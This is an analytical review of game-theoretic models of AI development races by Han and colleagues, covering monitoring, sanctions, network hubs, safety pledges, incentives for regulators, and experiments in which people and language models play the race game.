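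For races of five teams, Han and colleagues raise b to 6. With no monitoring, each safe team then earns 0.2 per round and each unsafe team earns 1.2(1 − p_r), so the group earns more by being unsafe if the disaster risk is below 0.83. With two teams and the same b, that threshold is 0.33. CS becomes risk-dominant over AU at a risk of 0.17 with either number of teams. Under the model, risk-taking should be promoted between 0.17 and the upper threshold, a range about four times as wide with five teams as with two.

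Precautions are just as useful in the larger race, but they take up more of a fixed amount of revenue. If the market grew with the number of developers, or if developers could share the cost of safety research, much of this extra range would disappear.

### Monitoring as a cost

In the January revision, Han and colleagues suggested that less monitoring could raise welfare in a long race. For example, with a disaster risk of 0.2 and no monitoring, unsafe developers average 1.6 per round and safe ones 1, and imitation favours unsafe development (AU). Once monitoring rises past about 0.39, safe development (AS) becomes risk-dominant, although an unsafe population would still earn about 1.36 at that threshold. Past 0.61, the unsafe payoff falls below 1 and the race enters the compliance zone.

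Strong monitoring thus removes the dilemma by making the unsafe outcome worse, while safe developers earn 1 throughout. Unsafe developers lose revenue when the monitor catches both in the same round, because customers then buy from neither. The model includes this lost revenue but not the benefit to customers of avoiding an unsafe product.

Han and colleagues found that intermediate monitoring gives the highest welfare when the disaster risk is high, but the advantage is very small. At a risk of 0.75 with β = 0.01, the payoff and fixation formulas give an average payoff of 0.900 at a monitoring level of 0.1, 0.903 at 0.3 and 0.886 at 0.9. The difference of 0.003 between the first two is too small to justify choosing one level over the other. Heavy monitoring makes recklessness rarer, but it also reduces what developers earn while they remain reckless.

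"To Regulate or Not" also examined a harsher consequence of detection, in which an exposed developer loses its revenue for several rounds instead of one. In short races the results stayed the same, because the developer keeps its claim on the prize. In long races, a lasting penalty had the same effect as perfect monitoring. At a detection rate of 0.1, the monitor catches an unsafe developer after ten rounds on average, so a permanent loss of customers would leave it with almost no revenue from a race of a million steps.

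If each detection carries a temporary penalty of ten rounds' lost revenue, an unsafe developer facing a detection rate of 0.1 earns revenue in only about 47% of rounds, as if the monitoring level were 0.53. By the model's measure, that moves the race from weak monitoring into the range where AS makes developers too safe. A regulator who took the advice literally would therefore have to know how long customers stay away after a detection.

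### Whose welfare

The innovation zone and the advice to promote risk both depend on a measure of social welfare that counts only developers' payoffs, which is a severe restriction for a model of AI disasters. The shared-risk appendix extends the harm to rival developers, but not to anyone outside the race.

It is easy to see how much outsiders would matter. In a short race, a safe developer's share of the prize is worth B/(2W) per round. Suppose that a disaster also costs people outside the race k times that amount for each unsafe developer. Safety is then better for society when

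B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) · sB/(2W) − p_r · kB/(2W), which simplifies to p_r > (s − 1)/(s + k).

| Harm to outsiders (k) | Safety is better for society above a risk of (s = 1.5) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.04 |

The first row is Han and colleagues' boundary, and the others are not in their paper. If earlier harm counted for more, as an earlier prize does, the last two figures would fall to 0.17 and 0.03. Developers' behaviour would not change, since they do not bear the harm, and safety would still spread only when the probability of disaster was above 0.78. With k = 10, the dilemma zone therefore runs from 0.04 to 0.78, and the warning against over-regulating short races applies only when a disaster is very unlikely.

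The long-race result is even more sensitive to outsiders' losses. If outsiders lose as much in a disaster as the unsafe developer does, that developer's value to society falls from (1 − p_r)π_UU to (1 − 2p_r)π_UU. Safety is then better for society when π_SS > (1 − 2p_r)π_UU, which is also the uncorrected condition for CS to spread. At a monitoring level of 0.1, developers would become safe at a risk of 0.247, the same risk at which safety becomes better for society. If outsiders lost ten times as much as the developer, safety would be better for society above a risk of 0.045, and the remaining problem would be too little caution at risks between 0.045 and 0.247.

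The measure also omits the benefits of AI to its users, which could move the boundaries in the opposite direction. A medical AI that arrives years earlier may be worth far more to patients than to the company selling it. But leaving out both groups of outsiders doesn't make the measure neutral when the model is meant to inform policy on technologies that could cause a disaster.

Even developers have little to gain from taking risks in long races. In the dilemma zone, with the usual parameters, an all-unsafe population earns at most about 0.5 more per round than an all-safe one. In the short race from the earlier sections, with a disaster risk of 0.75, moving everyone from unsafe to safe development raises the average payoff by about 32 per round. Han and colleagues noted that welfare is much lower overall in long races. If regulators were unsure which kind of race they faced, wrongly encouraging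 risk in a short race would usually reduce developers' payoffs far more than wrongly encouraging safety in a long one.

### Limits and advice to regulators

In the January revision, Han and colleagues acknowledged several gaps in the model. Developers' conduct does not affect the length of the modelled race, although in practice exposed misconduct might delay everyone by provoking investigations or destroying public trust. The model also treats each race separately, but they thought that artificial general intelligence would probably require solving many subproblems, each with its own race and timescale, so a long race might be a series of short ones. That possibility complicates the advice on long races, because restraint could be justified at every stage of a project for which the model recommends encouraging risk overall.

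Han and colleagues argued that regulators need to know only whether a race will be short or long, not when it will end. This is true for very short and very long races. Between those extremes, the thresholds change gradually with the number of rounds, and a regulator would also need to know the disaster risk. In their later summary, Han and colleagues conceded that this risk is hard to estimate early because the data do not yet exist.

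In the same summary, they related the model to the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, which had raised the difficulty of deciding which technologies need regulation and when. They advised starting with a clear understanding of the race's timescale, because rules introduced at the wrong time or in the wrong circumstances could do harm. On this view, a regulator should consider the timescale as well as how dangerous a technology is.

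The European Union's AI law uses criteria other than the length of a race. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, explains that the law regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

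## Later models and evidence, 2020–2026: sanctions, networks, pledges and regulators

In the original model, an unsafe developer caught by monitoring can lose revenue but still win the prize. Later models by Han and various co-authors give developers and regulators stronger tools. Two studies from 2026 have people and language models play the game.

### Slowing rivals down or helping them along

In a January 2021 PLoS ONE paper on incentives, Han and colleagues let developers change each other's speed in a short race. A punishing developer always plays SAFE. If its rival has just played UNSAFE, it slows the rival down and loses some speed itself. It might do this by reporting the rival to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to share research.

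Suppose the sanction takes the same amount of speed, a, from both sides. The punisher still loses the race, but the race lasts longer, so the prize is worth less per round to the winner. If a is at least s, neither side makes progress and nobody collects the prize. Safety then spreads at any disaster risk above 1 − 1/s, and the dilemma zone disappears. With a weaker sanction the race lasts r = (W − a)/(s − a) rounds, and the derivation gives

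p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

The preprint has 2Wr in place of 2W/r, which must be a misprint. Without a sanction, 2W/r gives the familiar threshold of 0.78 for s = 1.5, while 2Wr would put it above 0.999 in a race of 100 steps. In the journal version, Han and colleagues still write that the condition is easier to meet when r is smaller, which is backwards. Their advice to slow the rival as much as possible is right, however. With the corrected formula, a sanction of 0.5 lowers the threshold to about 0.72, and a sanction of 1 to 0.60.

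This deterrent relies on counting payoffs per round. If payoffs were counted per race, an equal sanction would hardly matter unless it stopped the race, because a reckless developer that arrives late still wins the whole prize.

Sanctions that slow the rival much more than the punisher work differently, because the careful developer can then win. If punishing slows the punisher by 0.3 steps per round and the rival by 1, the punisher moves at 0.7 steps per round and the reckless developer at 0.5. Safety then spreads even if there is no risk of disaster. At a risk of 0.1 without monitoring, developers would end up earning 51 per round, compared with 69 if all were unsafe. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, again counting only the developers' own payoffs.

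They also studied a rewarding developer, which always plays SAFE and speeds up a rival that does the same, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. If the help adds g to the rival's speed and costs the giver h, rewarding developers are risk-dominant over AU when

p_r > 1 − (1 + g − h)/(3s).

With g = 3, h = 1.5 and s = 1.5, the threshold is 0.44. These values are generous, because two developers who help each other advance 2.5 steps per round, faster than a reckless developer.

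Even so, rewarding developers never last. AS developers displace them by accepting the help without returning it, then AU displaces AS, and the cycle starts again. Rewards reduce recklessness in the dilemma zone, but usually less than sanctions do. At low risk, rewards leave AU dominant. Han and colleagues count this as an advantage over punishment, but their own payoffs make that doubtful. In the example above, a population of rewarding developers would earn 126 per round, compared with at most 77 for an unsafe one, so the developers themselves lose when recklessness returns.

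Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while the risk is unknown, and that sanctions suit technologies already known to be dangerous, such as new aircraft and medical products.

### A few well-connected developers

In the original model, every developer is equally likely to race any other. Cimpeanu and colleagues instead placed AS and AU developers on networks, where each one races and imitates only its neighbours. One network was a square grid of 1,024 developers with four neighbours each. The others were "scale-free" networks of 1,000 developers, which also averaged four connections per developer but had a few hubs with far more. Cimpeanu and colleagues built these in two ways, one of which produced many triangles, in which a developer's rivals also race each other.

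The grid made almost no difference. Safe behaviour became common in much of the short-race dilemma zone on the scale-free networks, especially those with many triangles.

A hub's income helps explain why. In an invented example, a hub has 50 rivals in the short race, with a disaster risk of 0.5 and a monitoring level of 0.5. The hub earns 2,550 when everyone is safe. If it turns reckless, its income first rises to 3,780, then falls to about 1,910 once its neighbours copy it. A safe hub still earns 2,550 when its neighbours copy it, so over time the richest developers to imitate tend to be safe ones.

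The effect depends on adding up a developer's payoffs from all its races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided the total by the number of neighbours, the results were much like those for the grid. Diversity therefore helps only if developers copy the rival with the largest total profit, regardless of its profit per race. A small firm may well imitate a large one because of its size, but nobody has shown that safety practices spread this way. Policymakers would need that evidence before acting on Cimpeanu and colleagues' suggestion to increase diversity in the network.

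They then committed the best-connected developers to always acting safely. In short races with a disaster risk of 0.5, this sharply reduced unsafe behaviour among the rest. In races of a million steps, a single committed developer at the largest hub made the whole population safe in most runs, even where developers would have earned more by taking risks. The position of committed developers in the network mattered much more than their number or payoffs. Committing 10% of a well-mixed population had very little effect, and giving well-connected committed developers extra speed or enormous payoffs improved the results only slightly.

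### Pledges that developers can refuse

A regulator who punishes all unsafe development has to know whether the risk is high enough to justify it. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, avoid this problem by punishing only broken promises. Before a race, each developer can offer to pledge that it will play SAFE. The pledge takes effect only if both offer it, and a developer that breaks it loses speed. There are five strategies:

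| Strategy | Offers a pledge? | Conduct in the race |
|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | SAFE if the rival also pledges, otherwise UNSAFE; never punishes |
| PS | Yes | As AS-in, but punishes a rival that breaks its pledge |
| AU-in | Yes | Always UNSAFE, so it breaks any pledge |
| AS-out | No | Always SAFE |
| AU-out | No | Always UNSAFE |

In a short race with s = 1.5, AU-out dominated in the innovation zone, PS in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and AS-out at higher risks. Sanctions that hurt the target a lot and the punisher little no longer suppressed speed at low risk, because developers who wanted to take risks declined to pledge. In the dilemma zone, when sanctions placed a heavy burden on the punisher, pledges reduced unsafe behaviour more than punishment alone did. The results were similar when an outside institution imposed the punishment, though weaker if the penalty was small.

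Punishment isn't what defeats the developers who refuse to sign. A PS developer that meets AU-out plays UNSAFE from the first round, so it ties instead of losing. Leaving out revenue and the cost of pledging, and measuring the prize in units of B/(2W), PS is risk-dominant over AU-out when

1 + (1 − p_r)s > 2(1 − p_r)s, which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/s.

This is exactly the boundary above which developers earn more by being safe. The derivation is not in the paper. A developer can take a rival's refusal to pledge as a warning before the race starts, whereas a developer playing CS finds out about its rival only after a costly SAFE round. Sanctions are still necessary against developers playing AU-in, who sign the pledge and then cheat, and Han and colleagues found that some cheats can survive when punishment is inefficient.

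The paper covers only two-party pledges, but the same reasoning extends to larger races. If a pledge binds only when all N teams sign, and signatories otherwise play UNSAFE, the threshold stays at 1 − 1/s for any N. For ten teams with s = 1.5, the threshold is 0.33 instead of 0.98. This is a large improvement in theory, but a single refusal releases every team, and each team must be able to tell whether the others are keeping the pledge.

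Han later presented voluntary pledges as a way around the lack of early data on risk, but they solve that problem only for the developers' own interests. In the earlier example with heavy harm to outsiders (k = 10), safety is better for society at any risk above 0.04, yet developers would have reason to sign only above 0.33. Between those levels, voluntary pledges fall short because developers are free to refuse them.

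### Regulators who have to be paid

In the race model, the monitoring level is fixed and nobody pays for it. Later models make enforcement a choice. Bova and colleagues studied a proposed market in which governments set safety targets and AI companies buy services from private regulators to show that they meet the targets. If regulators earn rewards only for catching unsafe companies, companies are likely to adapt to the level of scrutiny, and regulators then have little reason to develop better tests. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding payment when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found.

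Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, added users. Their model has three populations, each of which imitates its own most successful members. Users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, creators decide whether to pay c_P to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to pay c_R to enforce the rules. Let x, y and z be the shares of users who trust, creators who comply and regulators who enforce. If u is the penalty for an unsafe creator and v is the regulator's cost of imposing it, then

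creators' gain from complying = uxz − c_P

regulators' gain from enforcing = −c_R − x(1 − y)v.

The regulators' gain is always negative, so they learn to stop enforcing. Creators then have no reason to comply, however heavy the penalty.

Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. The first rewards regulators for each unsafe creator they catch, which makes enforcement worthwhile while there are enough unsafe creators to catch. The reward can't sustain full compliance, because once all creators comply, enforcement again brings only a cost. The second has users refuse AI systems when the regulator has a bad reputation. Regulators get their funding, b_R, only when users adopt AI, so lax enforcement now loses them that money. When all users trust conditionally and all creators comply, the gain from enforcing is b_R − c_R, so good regulation can last if the funding exceeds the cost of enforcement,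 c_R. But it can't get started if no users trust AI, because there is then no funding to gain and enforcing only costs money.

This solution requires users to know which regulators do their job. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can investigate developers, a softer form of regulation. *Trust or Check?* (2026) replaces the single decision to adopt with a repeated game, in which users show trust by checking a system less often. In this game, making checks easier for users helps keep developers trustworthy.

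Enforcement is more realistic in these models than in the original, but competition is less so. The three-population model has no speeds, finishing line or prize for coming first. It therefore can't be used to test whether a well-funded regulator would be strong enough in the last stretch of a short race, where enforcement is hardest in the original model.

### People play the game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played one race against another participant. Each round used the payoffs and speeds of the unmonitored model, with the usual values of b, c and s. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and players didn't know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

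Only players who won or tied for first could suffer a disaster, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. A player's risk of disaster was the maximum risk (0.1, 0.6 or 0.9) multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen UNSAFE.

For a race of nine rounds, these payoffs make safety better for the pair above a risk of 0.13. CS is risk-dominant over AU above 0.59, and AS above 0.66 (none of these thresholds is in the paper). Behaviour should therefore be mostly unsafe at 0.1 and mostly safe at 0.9, with 0.6 close to the tipping point. Fernández Domingos and Han's own evolutionary model adds a fourth strategy, which starts with UNSAFE and then copies its rival. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, give its predictions at the main setting, and people did not behave that way:

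| Maximum disaster risk | UNSAFE play predicted | UNSAFE play by people, from round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.2% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 98.0% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 1.9% | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the hypothesis that people would be safer at 0.9 than at 0.6, but found no difference. In the 0.1 treatment, which they added later, people played UNSAFE significantly more often. Participants' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict how they raced.

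The evolutionary model fits better with very weak selection (β = 0.01) and a 5% rate of random strategy changes. This supports the model only modestly, because so much noise pulls every prediction towards an even split, and the observed figures are not far from even. The experiment also did not test imitation, because participants played a single race and had no population of more successful players to copy.

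It does offer some support for conditional strategies. In the main analysis, a player who had just played SAFE had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to UNSAFE if the rival had just played UNSAFE. The link with the rival's last move was weaker in the preregistered analysis (p = 0.057). Many players also opened with UNSAFE and then reacted to their rival. No strategy in the original model, including CS, does this.

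The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. After both players had chosen SAFE, those who were further behind were more likely to choose UNSAFE, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices (p = 0.048, versus p = 0.113 otherwise). After a player had chosen UNSAFE against a SAFE rival, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with players who were further behind less likely to choose UNSAFE.

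Researchers outside Han's group, including Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) and Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), have also modelled how competition between countries or developers can encourage risky technology. The experiment can't test whether competition has this effect, because every participant had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this and leave pledges, monitoring and liability to future experiments.

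### Language models play it too

Pham and colleagues, including the two researchers who ran the human experiment, gave the same two-player game to seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose UNSAFE 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. Individual people varied widely, while most models kept to a narrow range of behaviour.

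Claude Opus 5 came closest to the sharp switch that the theory predicts. It almost always played UNSAFE at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its average UNSAFE rate of 33% suggests that it also mostly played safe at a risk of 0.6, where the evolutionary model predicts recklessness. Playing safe there would be the best policy for two players who could count on each other to act alike, as two copies of one model perhaps can.

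The models chose UNSAFE 50 to 98 percentage points more often when their instructions described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious. One sentence in the instructions could therefore change how safely such agents act if a laboratory used them to make development decisions.

It is less clear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly 22% of the time. This result is a reason for caution about small models, but it is weak evidence about larger ones.

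Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano played UNSAFE 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither shows the steady decline in safety that one would expect from the original model as teams are added. However, the group shared a revenue of 4 per round whatever its size, so five safe developers would each have lost 0.2 per round. Pham and colleagues don't attribute the differences to group size alone.
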